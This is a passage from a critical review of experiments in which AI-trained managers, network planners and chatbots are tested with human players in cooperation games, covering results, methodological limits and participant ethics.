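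A calculating player could exploit this, though. Suppose only one player keeps everything and the other three respond by returning 80%. The field recovers so fast that the free rider collects about 99 coins in five rounds, compared with 71 for someone in a group where everyone returns 71%. The plan fails if the others stick to 71%, because the field then stays at 150 and the free rider stays out. Tacchetti and colleagues warn about this kind of weakness in learned mechanisms, which have no guarantee against strategic players. They think it may well be possible to train a player that seriously disrupts one.

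### More money but lower ratings

In the second experiment, 40 groups each played under the proportional rule, the simple rule and the agent. The simple rule and the agent both produced a higher surplus than the proportional rule and didn't differ significantly from each other. Groups were more equal under the simple rule than under either of the other two.

The researchers then trained new virtual players on all 990 games they had collected and used those players to train a new agent. In the third experiment, 80 groups played under this agent and 80 under the simple rule. The agent's groups earned more (p < .05), but the simple rule's groups were again more equal (p < .001). In a random pair of games, one under each manager, the agent's group earned more about 61% of the time, and the simple rule's group was more equal about 76% of the time.

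In both experiments, participants also rated their manager on eight statements, such as whether its policy was fair and whether they would like to play with it again. Koster and colleagues report that people "unequivocally preferred" the simple rule, although a different manager earned them the most money in the third experiment. Participants rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging contributions, and they were keener to play with it again.

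Calling this a preference goes a little too far, because the researchers compared ratings from different groups of people, each of which had played with only one manager. Participants also did not vote on the two managers and could not choose one for another paid game.

A bigger problem is that the researchers explained beforehand how only one of the managers works. Players under the simple rule read that when there are lots of flowers, the manager tends to give some to everyone, and when there are few, it gives more to the players who returned the most. Players under the agent learned only its goal. The explanation itself probably made the simple rule easier to understand.

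The unequal explanations could have affected the other ratings too. Players under the agent read that it aimed for "all players" to "make the maximum amount of money possible", but the researchers had trained it to maximise the total, which could still involve giving some people nothing for a while. A player who had just received no flowers could reasonably conclude that the manager was failing at its stated aim. Under the simple rule, the same player would at least have known why they received none and what would change that.

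The ratings may have causes unrelated to the instructions. Groups under the simple rule were more equal, which some people may have valued for its own sake. According to the preprint, the agents also sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the simple rule did much less often. Such an exclusion would look arbitrary to the player, however well someone had explained the general policy.

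The experiments can't separate these explanations. Researchers could test them by running the simple rule without its description, or by telling the agent's players about the habits already found, such as the short exclusions. The Democratic AI network's good ratings for transparency suggest that a lack of explanation doesn't always hurt a learned rule, but that network, unlike this one, had learned to win votes.

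The lack of explanation may also make the new agent's lead in earnings more impressive, because its players had to work out for themselves how to respond to it. But the lead was modest, and Tacchetti and colleagues point out that transparency helps make social policies legitimate. They suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between how powerful a learning system is and how well people can understand it. The trade-off was mild in this game, because a formula with one adjustable number provided most of the network's benefit.

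In simulation, Koster and colleagues also added a penalty for inequality to the agent's objective. The more weight they gave it, the more equal the players' earnings became and the less the players earned in total. The researchers didn't test these versions with people, so it's unclear whether more equality would have improved the ratings.

### Three games in a row

People might do badly under a rule just because they haven't got used to it, so in the fourth experiment 80 groups played three games each, half of them under the new agent and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. This time, every round counted towards the bonus.

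Groups under the agent earned more than groups under the proportional rule in all three games, and the gap grew. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen group under the agent out-earned a randomly chosen group under the proportional rule about 64% of the time in the first game, 82% in the second and 90% in the third. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the agent and fell under the proportional rule.

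Players under the proportional rule read that the field would last if everyone kept 29%, so ignorance of the 71% figure can't explain the rule's poor results. But they also read in the same text that any one player could be better off taking more. Under this rule, that's true only in the short run, because keeping more than 29% shrinks a player's own later offers and, while the field is less than full, doesn't affect anyone else's. The advice may have encouraged some players to take too much, which would have made the agent's lead look larger.

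This experiment didn't include the simple rule. It would have been the more interesting comparison, because three games would have given players time to discover that they can gain by free riding when the others are quick to refill the field.

### How well the virtual players predicted people

Simulations with the virtual players predicted the human games closely. Koster and colleagues plotted the simulated and human games for each manager in the first experiment by surplus, equality, number of active players and how long the field lasted, and the two sets overlapped heavily. The simulations also predicted that players would earn about as much under the simple rule as under the first agent, although the virtual players' training had not included that rule. Before the third experiment, simulations with retrained virtual players roughly predicted its result, which was a higher surplus under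 the new agent and more equality under the simple rule.

This is a better record than the models of people had in HCMD-zero, where each model's predictions got worse as the rule changed. The training data may explain part of the difference. More than 40% of the first 537 games were played under prototypes of the agent, so the virtual players were trained partly on how people respond to something like it, whereas HCMD-zero started from a random rule.

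The researchers also simulated games far longer than any they checked with people, whose games lasted at most about 40 rounds. When the virtual players could continue for up to 1,000 rounds, the field lasted 271 rounds on average under the first agent, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal one. Tacchetti and colleagues note that models which imitate people can miss the point at which a whole group switches from one pattern of behaviour to another, as when enough people own a telephone for everyone else to want one. A group that shares a field for hundreds of rounds might reach such a point, for better or worse.

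The virtual players also could not predict the ratings, because they only output a number of coins to return and do not represent whether a person would find a manager unfair or hard to follow. From the simulation alone, the researchers would have known about the trade-off between surplus and equality, but would have had no reason to expect people to rate the higher-earning manager lower.

### A planner trained without people

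*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, June 2026) studies the problem on a network, with simulated players instead of people. The 50 players have four neighbours each on average, and each player is the centre of a small pool shared with those neighbours. Players who cooperate contribute to their own pool and their neighbours' pools. The pools then grow by up to 50%, and a planner divides each one among its members.

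The simulated players don't plan or remember anything. In each step, player $i$ picks a random neighbour $j$ and copies that neighbour's choice to cooperate or not with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(r_i-r_j)/\kappa}},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are what the two have just gained and $\kappa$, which is normally 1, sets how random the copying is. If the neighbour gained 2 units more, the player copies them 88% of the time. A player whose savings fall too low can't cooperate at all.

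Equal splits drove cooperation to nearly zero. Proportional splits kept about half the players cooperating but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, because players who ran out of savings could never recover. On networks where a few players have many connections, the trained planner raised cooperation to almost 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. The two basic rules fail for similar reasons in both games, which is reassuring because the models are so different, but both games are designed so that poor players can get stuck.

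A simple rule did well here too. Oin and colleagues approximated the planner with a fixed rule that mixes equal shares, proportional shares and a share for the player at the pool's centre. The mixture depends on how much the members own and how many connections the central player has. They had trained the planner on runs of 200 steps. When they ran the simulation for 20,000 steps on new networks, the planner's results got worse on two of the four network types, while the simple rule's results held up on all four.

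Early in training, the planner imitated hand-written "teachers", including a version of Koster and colleagues' simple rule with a power of 13 instead of 22. With that rule among the teachers, seven of eight training runs reached more than 90% cooperation. With only the equal and proportional teachers, no run did, and average cooperation was 61%. With no teacher, the average was 5%. The simulation contained no human data, but it depended on a rule that other researchers had found with the help of thousands of people.

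On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the planner gave equal shares a weight of about 40% where the players were poorest and never more than about 12% elsewhere. Koster and colleagues' agent, which managed the field, instead shared most equally when flowers were plentiful.

The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because one concerns the players' savings and the other the size of a shared pool. The difference probably comes from the rules of the games. In the network, a player without enough savings can't contribute, so it makes sense to rescue the poor early, whereas in the field savings don't matter and anyone who gets a few flowers can return them. Before using either rule, a designer would need to know which game is closer to the real situation and whether people respond as the simulated players do. Oin and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed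 copying rule simplifies human decisions and suggest testing their mechanisms with human participants.

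## A network game: an AI planner that recommends who connects to whom

The referee in the public goods game and the manager of the flower field decided how much players received. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a social planner that only recommends which players should connect or disconnect, and players can refuse its recommendations.

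### One choice for all neighbours

Sixteen people play on a network that links some pairs as neighbours. In each of 15 rounds, every player chooses to cooperate or defect, and that choice applies to all their neighbours. Cooperating costs 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing, but a defector still collects from any neighbours who cooperate.

A player with four neighbours therefore pays 0.20 to cooperate, and the neighbours gain 0.40 between them.

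| Neighbours who cooperate | Player's result after cooperating | Player's result after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Two | 0 | 0.20 |
| None | −0.20 | 0 |

Defecting pays 0.20 more in every row, and a cooperator needs two cooperating neighbours to break even. Yet if everyone has four neighbours, each player earns 0.20 per round when everybody cooperates and nothing when nobody does.

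A player with $n$ neighbours always saves $0.05n$ by defecting, and the planner can't remove this temptation. But it can affect what people earn by changing who their neighbours are. In each round, a link between two cooperators earns each of them 0.05. A link between a cooperator and a defector costs the cooperator 0.05 and earns the defector 0.10. A link between two defectors earns neither anything.

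### Cutting ties with defectors

Researchers already knew that people cooperate more when they can choose their neighbours. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, had nearly 800 online volunteers play much the same game. As Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) describe in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, the software picked some pairs at random after each round, told one member of each pair what the other had just done, and let that person make or break the link. Cooperation held steady when the software picked 30% of pairs per round, but declined when it picked 10% or when links never changed.

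People mostly dropped defectors and sought out cooperators, so players who cooperated gained useful neighbours. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), players who started out uncooperative were twice as likely to become cooperative after others shunned them.

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, ran 90 networks with 1,529 people and found the most cooperation at intermediate rates of rewiring. When links changed too fast, defectors connected to new neighbours faster than cooperators could get away from them.

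Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, then added 16 simple hand-written bots to each group of 16 people, with the same costs and benefits that McKee and colleagues later used. Each bot had one human neighbour, always cooperated, and in every round offered that neighbour an extra chance to change a link. The researchers varied which link the bots offered to change and ran eight groups for each version.

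| What the bots offered | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Changing a link chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Making a link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Breaking a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Offering everyone links to cooperators helped defectors connect to cooperators, who then became discouraged. The results seemed to favour keeping defectors away from everyone else.

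In a further experiment, Shirado and Christakis gave a single bot five links and a mixed strategy. If a cooperating neighbour of the bot had a link to a defector, the bot suggested breaking it. Once all of that person's neighbours were cooperators, the bot offered them a link to another cooperator. The bot also raised cooperation in groups of 16 people, and by the later rounds it was mostly offering new links. The friendly approach of offering links, which had failed on its own, apparently worked once people had cut their links to defectors.

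### Training on bots with twelve numbers

McKee and colleagues let a network find its own strategy. Like the researchers in the referee and flower-field studies, they trained it on simulated people, but their bots were much simpler. After the first round, bot $i$ cooperates with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x_s+\beta_2 x_n+\beta_3 x_r+\theta_i)}},$$

where $x_s$ is the number of neighbours, $x_n$ is how many of them cooperated and $x_r$ is the share who did. This is a logistic function, like the voting formula in Democratic AI, so the bot becomes more likely to cooperate as the sum in the inner brackets grows. The last term, $\theta_i$, is the bot's own disposition, which the researchers drew at random so that some bots would be more generous than others. In the first round, when a bot knows nothing about its neighbours, only its disposition matters.

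A bot accepts advice with one of four fixed probabilities, depending on whether the advice is to make or break a link and whether that link is with a cooperator or a defector. The whole model has twelve parameters, which the researchers fitted to the choices of 560 people who had played under the three planners used for comparison.

The virtual players that Koster and colleagues trained for the flower field were neural networks with a memory, so they could in principle respond to how others had treated them over many rounds. These bots have no such memory, so one that defectors have exploited for ten rounds behaves exactly like one with the same neighbours that defectors have exploited once. But fitting the bots' twelve numbers takes much less data than training a neural network, and anyone can read from them whether having more neighbours makes a bot more or less cooperative. Like other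 virtual players, the bots had to extrapolate during training, because none of the 560 people had played under the trained planner.

The planner is a graph neural network, which takes players and links as input and passes information between them. After each round, it receives the current links and each player's latest choice, then recommends changes to the links. It has no memory of earlier rounds. Its reward combined the players' accumulated earnings with a measure of how good its recommendations were. McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies from different random starting values, each for up to 50 million simulated rounds. The copies learned similar strategies, and the researchers chose one of the best for the test with people.

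### Cooperation in the last round

| Planner | Groups | People | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed network) | 11 | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random advice | 13 | 208 | 57.0% |
| Rule that clusters cooperators | 11 | 176 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 208 | 77.7% |

On average, 69.5% of players cooperated in the first round. Cooperation then fell under the first three planners and rose under the trained one (p = .007). It was also higher under the trained planner than under the clustering rule (p < .001). Groups with the trained planner ended with higher earnings and less inequality than the others.

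The decline on the fixed network fits earlier work. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, found that people keep cooperating on a fixed network if the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost is greater than the number of neighbours each person has. Here the ratio is only two, so the condition would fail even with two neighbours each.

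The results for the two rewiring baselines are harder to reconcile with earlier experiments. The clustering rule, a version of Shirado and Christakis's approach, separates cooperators from defectors and then connects cooperators with one another. Shirado and Christakis's link-cutting bots had raised cooperation to 79.4%, slightly above what the trained planner achieved, but the new version ended at 61.2%. The random planner recommended changing 30% of all possible links, the rate at which Rand, Arbesman and Christakis had seen cooperation hold steady, but cooperation fell under it too. The experiments differ in many ways. For example, Shirado and Christakis's bots were themselves neighbours who always cooperated, and their games lasted 30 rounds. The trained planner beat one implementation of each older idea, which isn't the same as beating the best results those ideas have produced.

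The researchers needed data from the comparison groups to build the bots, so the groups with the trained planner must have played later. It is unlikely that the later participants were simply more cooperative, because cooperation fell steeply under two of the follow-up planners, which the researchers also tested later.

### Keeping defectors within reach

The planner's advice depended heavily on what the two players in a pair had just done.

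| Last choices in the pair | Recommends a link if there is none | Recommends breaking an existing link |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

Based on these percentages and the number of pairs of each kind, the trained planner made about 35 recommendations per round in each group. The random planner made 36, so the trained planner didn't succeed just by giving more advice.

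The middle row does not show how the planner's recommendations changed over time. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, but only 0.9 in the last four. By then, the planner had also become much more likely to recommend breaking links between cooperators and defectors.

The resulting network had a core of players with many links, 96.7% of whom were cooperators, and a periphery of players with few links, 61.2% of whom were defectors. But the planner separated defectors from one another, so a typical defector's few neighbours were nearly all cooperators. Under the clustering rule, defectors tended to end up linked to other defectors.

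McKee and colleagues call this approach conciliatory. It is more conciliatory than earlier methods, but still far from lenient. A defector loses many links and keeps a few good ones.

### A simple rule, and two crowded networks

To check whether the AI planner's apparently simple strategy depended on something they had missed, McKee and colleagues wrote an "encouragement" planner that uses only the two players' last choices and the round number, much as Koster and colleagues reduced their field manager to a formula. If one player cooperated and the other defected, for example, it recommends breaking their link with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last.

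The simple rule raised cooperation about as much as the trained planner did, with no significant difference between them. It also produced the same kind of core and periphery, although it uses no information about the network beyond the pair being evaluated. So the graph neural network helped find the strategy but apparently isn't needed to carry it out.

Networks under both planners also had unusually many links, which might have been the real reason for their success. The researchers tested this with two more planners. One matched the trained planner's number of links without considering anyone's choices, and the other tried to connect as many people as possible.

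| Follow-up planner | Groups | People | Trend in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement rule | 14 | 224 | 0.04 |
| Same number of links, ignores choices | 12 | 192 | −0.17 |
| As many links as possible | 13 | 208 | −0.51 |

The trend comes from a statistical model, in which a negative number means people became less likely to cooperate as the game went on. The trend was 0.04 for the trained planner and −0.24 for the fixed network, so connecting everyone was far worse than doing nothing. A player with links to all 15 others pays 0.75 per round to cooperate.

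These tests show that a dense network alone is not enough. McKee and colleagues also take them as support for an encouraging approach to defectors, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. Both failed planners ignored people's choices, so they neither encouraged defectors nor protected cooperators. The clustering rule protected cooperators, but its networks had fewer links. The researchers didn't test a planner that shut defectors out while creating equally dense networks, which would show whether the leniency itself matters.

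### Why cooperate when defecting pays?

Earlier researchers attributed the effect of rewiring largely to earnings. When cooperators cluster, defectors earn less and less, which gives them a reason to change. In the groups with Shirado and Christakis's link-cutting bots, cooperators gradually overtook defectors in earnings. Under the trained planner, cooperation rose even though defectors kept earning more than cooperators on average.

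The bots' formula helps explain how the planner could learn such a strategy. A bot becomes more or less cooperative depending on its neighbours, but the formula has no separate term for earnings and doesn't let a bot compare its income with anyone else's. Training therefore gave the planner no particular incentive to make defectors poorer. Surprisingly, the strategy also worked with people, who can care about money.

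McKee and colleagues conclude that short-term gain can explain only part of what people did, and that fairness and conformity probably contributed. A player whose neighbours all pay to benefit them may feel it's unfair to give nothing back, and may also just copy them. The experiment can't separate these motives, because every neighbour who cooperates both benefits the player and sets an example.

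Self-interest could also explain cooperation, at least for players who think ahead. A defector with five neighbours, all of whom cooperate, earns 0.50 per round. Switching to cooperation immediately cuts this to 0.25. But by the last round, cooperators under the trained planner had about six more neighbours than defectors. With eleven neighbours, the same player would earn 0.45 if ten of them cooperated and 0.55 if all did. Cooperating could therefore reduce a player's earnings only slightly in the long run, or even raise them.

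Average earnings can also be misleading here. A popular cooperator who defects once with eleven cooperating neighbours earns 1.10 in that round, which raises the defectors' average, and starts to lose links only afterwards. Defectors could therefore earn more on average in every round even if a player who always defected would earn less over the whole game than one who always cooperated. Comparing the total earnings of consistent defectors and consistent cooperators would be more informative.

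Data from the 2011 experiment offer some support for both conformity and foresight. Jordan and colleagues reanalysed them and found that, over the whole game, defectors were more likely to start cooperating when more of their neighbours cooperated. They also describe defectors in the fast-changing networks as fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, and suggest that these people hoped to attract new partners.

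The size of the neighbourhood may matter too. Cooperating with five neighbours costs less than half as much as cooperating with eleven. Shirado and Christakis found that, for a given number of cooperating neighbours, people with more neighbours were less likely to cooperate. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* gives another possible reason, that people in larger groups feel their contribution makes less difference. By contrast, Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found no significant difference in average contributions between five fixed network shapes. The success of the trained planner's networks may have depended less on their shape than on which people held which positions.

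Several changes to the game would help to separate these explanations:

- Researchers could show defectors the choices of a cooperative group that gives them nothing. If people conform, this should still make them more cooperative, but they would owe that group nothing in return.
- They could freeze the network halfway through and tell everyone. Players who had cooperated only to gain links would then have no reason to continue.
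- They could lower the cost per neighbour in large neighbourhoods so that cooperating costs everyone the same in total. If small neighbourhoods work because they are cheap, their advantage should shrink.

Some players may also not fully understand the game. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021) proposes a "confused learners" hypothesis, in which people start out uncertain or mistaken about how to earn the most. A confused defector who loses four cooperating neighbours sees their income drop by 0.40 per round and may conclude that defecting doesn't pay, even though it still earns more than cooperating with the neighbours who remain.

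More than one of these motives probably affects people's choices. *Homo cooperans* (2026), a two-player experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries, found that about two thirds cooperated, close to the first-round figure here. Their choices depended both on what they expected others to do and on what they thought people ought to do.

### The right to refuse

Players could accept or refuse every recommendation, and cooperation still rose, so the planner didn't need the power to force people to connect or disconnect. McKee and colleagues describe each acceptance or refusal as a revealed preference, like the choice in one of the Coins experiments between playing again with the same agent and playing alone.

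People who accept the planner's recommendations aren't necessarily expressing a preference about the planner. A defector gains 0.10 per round by accepting a link to a cooperator, and a cooperator saves 0.05 by dropping a defector, so people would accept this advice from anyone. It is more telling when a cooperator agrees to connect with a defector, because the cooperator loses 0.05 per round unless the defector changes. Agreeing to that link requires some generosity, some hope that the defector will change, or some trust in the advice.

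Players could also refuse only one link at a time. Unlike dissatisfied Coins players, who could leave their partner, they couldn't leave the planner altogether. Nor did they vote between planners, as players in Democratic AI did. So we can't tell from this experiment whether people would prefer this planner, the clustering rule or no planner at all. Cooperators might object if they learned that the planner was recommending links between them and defectors who earned more than they did. McKee and colleagues suggest letting people opt out, and they ask who should direct and fund such systems.

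People don't necessarily reject advice when they know it comes from a bot. When Shirado and Christakis told players which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them, the link-cutting bots still worked. But that advice protected the person who received it, and people might be more suspicious of advice to connect with a defector.

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that opaque algorithms that shape human networks could have unwanted side effects, such as the polarised opinions found on social media. The encouragement rule would at least be easy to publish, but players could then exploit it. The rule almost never recommends dropping a defector in the first round, so a player who knew this could defect early at little risk and start cooperating once the rule became stricter.

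## Who took part, what they were told and how far the results reach

McKee and colleagues quizzed recruits on the rules of the network game with three questions. The 74.2% who got all three right went on to play, and the others received a show-up payment. The cooperation rates under the planner therefore describe people who understood the rules well enough to pass a short test. The quarter who failed might have behaved differently, and a real system that recommended connections would have to deal with people like them too.

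Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. For the flower-field study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster and colleagues recruited 4,952 of them from the UK and the USA through Prolific, for sessions of about 15 to 35 minutes. They collected no demographic data, so they can't tell whether their manager works better with some age groups than with others. McKee and colleagues, who did collect such data, reported that their 1,392 players were 36.7 years old on average and that 44.9% were women. Some sessions were much shorter. In the Coins partner-choice study, people decided whether to keep an agent after playing a single round with it.

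With a narrow sample, the absolute figures are the least likely to hold for other people. There is no reason to expect another group under the same planner to cooperate at exactly 77.7%. Comparisons are more reliable, because when researchers randomly assign people from one pool to different rules, they can attribute a difference in results to the rules. But a comparison can also change if populations differ in something the rule relies on. The flower manager shuts players out for a few rounds and then depends on them returning coins when it lets them back in. People who resent being shut out might keep the coins instead, and nobody has checked whether such people are more common outside the UK and the USA.

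The stakes were small. Each coin in the flower game was worth £0.008, so a player who kept 14 coins in a round earned about 11 pence. People may give less when more money is involved. Players also hadn't earned their starting coins. In the Democratic AI game, chance decided who became the head player, and a head player who had earned the larger endowment might be less willing to vote for a rule that rewards the fraction of the endowment given rather than the amount. This could change which redistribution rule wins and by how much.

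In the flower-field experiments, the agent's lead over the proportional rule grew when the same groups played three games in a row, so it wasn't just an advantage with beginners. The sessions were still too short to show what happens over months, when players could build reputations or find ways around a rule.

### When one player stops responding

Players in the flower-field game had 90 seconds to respond. The first time a player ran out of time, the software used the amount shown on their slider. The second time, it replaced them with a bot that responded at random, and Koster and colleagues excluded the whole game from the analysis. They excluded about 10% of games this way. If players dropped out independently, a dropout rate of only about 2.6% would produce that share.

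Even with random assignment, a comparison can still be biased if people leave because of the rule they are under. A player whom the proportional rule shut out in round 3 had nothing to decide for the other 37 rounds and may well have left. Discarding such games would remove some of that rule's worst results, so the agent's true advantage could be larger than the published one. This is a guess, because the researchers give only the overall figure of 10%, not one for each manager.

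McKee and colleagues removed players who didn't respond and let the others continue. Groups of 16 ended with 14.6 players on average. If the missing players were mostly defectors, the final cooperation rates are too high. We can check how much this might matter by deliberately assuming the worst for the trained planner. Suppose every group lost the average number of players, and that in the last round all the missing players would have defected under the trained planner and cooperated under the other planners.

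| Planner | Reported cooperation in round 15 | Cooperation under the unfair assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed network) | 42.8% | 47.8% |
| Random advice | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Rule that clusters cooperators | 61.2% | 64.6% |
| Trained planner | 77.7% | 70.9% |

The trained planner still ranks first, but the groups started at an average of 69.5% cooperation, so cooperation would have risen only slightly during the game. This calculation ignores any effect the missing players would have had on their neighbours.

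### Repeats by the same laboratory

Researchers at Google DeepMind did most of the work on rule designers: HCRM, HCMD-zero, the flower manager and the network planner. The teams overlap, and Jan Balaguer worked on all four projects. The company's researchers also produced the Coins experiments and Fictitious Co-Play.

Some of this work includes repeat tests. The first flower agent earned more than the proportional rule with two separate sets of participants, and its successor did so with a third. A lucky sample is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the results could still depend on something all these experiments share, such as the screens, the wording of the instructions or the habits of Prolific users.

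Research on Overcooked shows why outside tests matter. Many groups have built agents for the game, and when Liang and colleagues retested Fictitious Co-Play and the 2019 virtual-player method, Fictitious Co-Play no longer did better. The rule designers have had less outside testing with people.

Outsiders can at least check the calculations. Koster and colleagues published the flower-field data and the code for their statistics, and McKee and colleagues published the data behind all their analyses and figures. The simple flower rule and the encouragement planner could also be tested with new people without retraining a network. Both are short hand-written rules, so any laboratory that can program an online game could run them.

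### Does the word "AI" matter?

People usually encounter an agent's behaviour together with the label "AI", and experiments with trained agents rarely separate the effects of the two. Participants in the first Overcooked study knew that their partner was an AI, whereas players in the flower field game read about a "manager" and voters in Democratic AI saw only the labels "A" and "B".

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, varied what players were told about a bot independently of how it behaved. In each group, three people and a bot played ten rounds of a public goods game with 100 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.5. Some groups read that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Players saw only the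 group's total contribution.

The label made almost no difference to how much the 236 participants contributed. On average, they gave 0.4 tokens less with an "AI" than with a "human", with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues concluded that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens, a limit they hadn't specified before collecting the data. They may also have been a little too confident, because they analysed the participants as individuals although the three people in each group influenced one another. An analysis that accounted for the roughly 80 groups might give an interval that extends beyond 5 tokens.

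They interpret the result as evidence that people follow the group's behaviour rather than the label, and people did give more after rounds in which the others had given more. But the bot's own behaviour hardly mattered either, even though it should have been easy to notice. A bot that gives all 100 tokens adds 1.5 × 100 / 4 = 37.5 tokens to every player's payout in every round, while a free-riding bot adds none. Since people barely reacted to that difference, it isn't surprising that they didn't react to the label.

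The label may also have had no effect because anyone who held back tokens to exploit the AI would have taken them from two humans as well. In the two-player Trust game, where Karpus and colleagues found that people readily exploit a cooperative AI, only the machine loses. Mutzner and colleagues think a label might matter more if players could see each member's contribution or if most of the group were machines.

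### Partners that can talk

The trained agents in Overcooked, Coins and Hanabi couldn't explain themselves, so people had to infer what they intended from their moves and, in Hanabi, from their hints about cards. The network planner could recommend a link but couldn't give a reason for it. Many people now deal with AI systems mainly by talking to them, so it's unclear whether results from silent agents still apply.

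In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2025. The 234 participants played seven games each, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. In each round, a player earned 30 points if both cooperated, 17 if both defected, 37 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. The instructions stated plainly when a participant's partner was an AI chatbot.

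Why should talk help in such a game? Suppose the partner is one of two types: a reciprocator, who cooperates until you defect and never again afterwards, or someone who always defects. With a reciprocator, cooperating throughout is worth 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points on average. Defecting brings 37 points at once and 17 a round from then on, for a total of

$$37 + \frac{0.8 \times 17}{1-0.8} = 105.$$

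With a partner who always defects, you earn 85 by defecting from the start and 68 if you cooperate once before giving up. Opening with cooperation therefore gains 45 points with the first type and loses 17 with the second. If $p$ is the chance that the partner reciprocates, opening with cooperation pays when

$$45p > 17(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is above about 27%. The best move depends on what you believe about a partner you've never met, and a promise can change that belief before the first round.

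One chat before each game raised participants' own cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. The table instead shows the share of rounds in which both players cooperated.

| Partner and chat | People | Laboratory | First three games | Last three games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | Birmingham | 34.3% | 52.2% | 45.3% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 72 | Lancaster | 79.1% | 82.6% | 81.2% |
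| AI, chat before every round | 54 | Lancaster | 82.6% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | Birmingham | 65.1% | 69.9% | 69.0% |

The AI behaved much the same at the start of a game whether or not it could talk. Without chat, it cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, but only 50–65% of the people did. They were suspicious of a partner that was ready to cooperate. The rise from 34.3% to 52.2% suggests that some of them gradually learned by playing that the AI was ready to cooperate, while the people who could chat didn't need to learn it that way.

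As the table shows, the comparison is flawed because Anwar and Georgalos ran the AI groups with chat at one university and the group without chat at another, after running out of volunteers at the first. However, both laboratories recruited mostly undergraduates, and a gap of 35 percentage points seems too large to come from the change of university. The human pairs, who could chat, also cooperated much more than the AI group without chat at the same laboratory. This is some further evidence that chat mattered, although the two groups also had different kinds of partner. The evidence for a difference between human and AI partners is weaker. Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI, but this difference was on the edge of statistical significance and was no longer clear in the last three games.

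The partner that used the chat also usually kept its promises. When cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first. So the experiment shows that people will believe a machine's promises, but not how quickly they would stop believing a machine that broke them.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), whom Anwar and Georgalos cite, described a trade-off between telling people that their partner is an algorithm and getting efficient cooperation from them, which gives designers a reason not to tell them. In the 2026 experiment, people knew they were talking to an AI and cooperated at least as much as they did with a human, so designers may gain little by hiding that a partner is an AI if it can talk. To measure the effect of disclosure directly, Anwar and Georgalos would have needed another group that chatted with the AI without knowing what it was.

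### Consent, pay and the right to leave

Kevin McKee, who worked on the Coins and network experiments, also examined how AI researchers treat the people in their studies. For *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), he had a language model read every paper from several years of two major AI conferences. Roughly 9% of the papers involved new data from people. The table shows how many of those reported three basic practices.

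| Practice reported | NeurIPS papers, 2021–2022 | AAAI papers, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ethics review | 53.6% | 9.9% |
| Participants' consent | 43.8% | 2.6% |
| Payment | 33.6% | 19.5% |

Some researchers may have asked for consent without reporting it, and the language model may have missed some statements. But psychology researchers routinely include such statements, and many journals in the field require them.

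McKee recommends that researchers get an independent review, tell people what the study is for, pay at least a living wage and avoid deception where possible. People should also be able to leave at any time and be paid for the time they have spent. He raises a further concern that applies especially to AI, where companies run much of the research and their interests may conflict with those of participants. He works for one of these companies, Google DeepMind.

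The flower-field and network studies do well on the basic points. Both papers report consent, pay and a review by DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee. The company runs this committee, but its chair and members are outside academics, which makes it more independent than a panel of employees but less so than a committee at another institution. Flower-field players earned around £15 an hour. Players in the network game earned $11.79 on average for 26.5 minutes, or almost $27 an hour. McKee cites a study that found a median wage of only $2 an hour on one popular platform.

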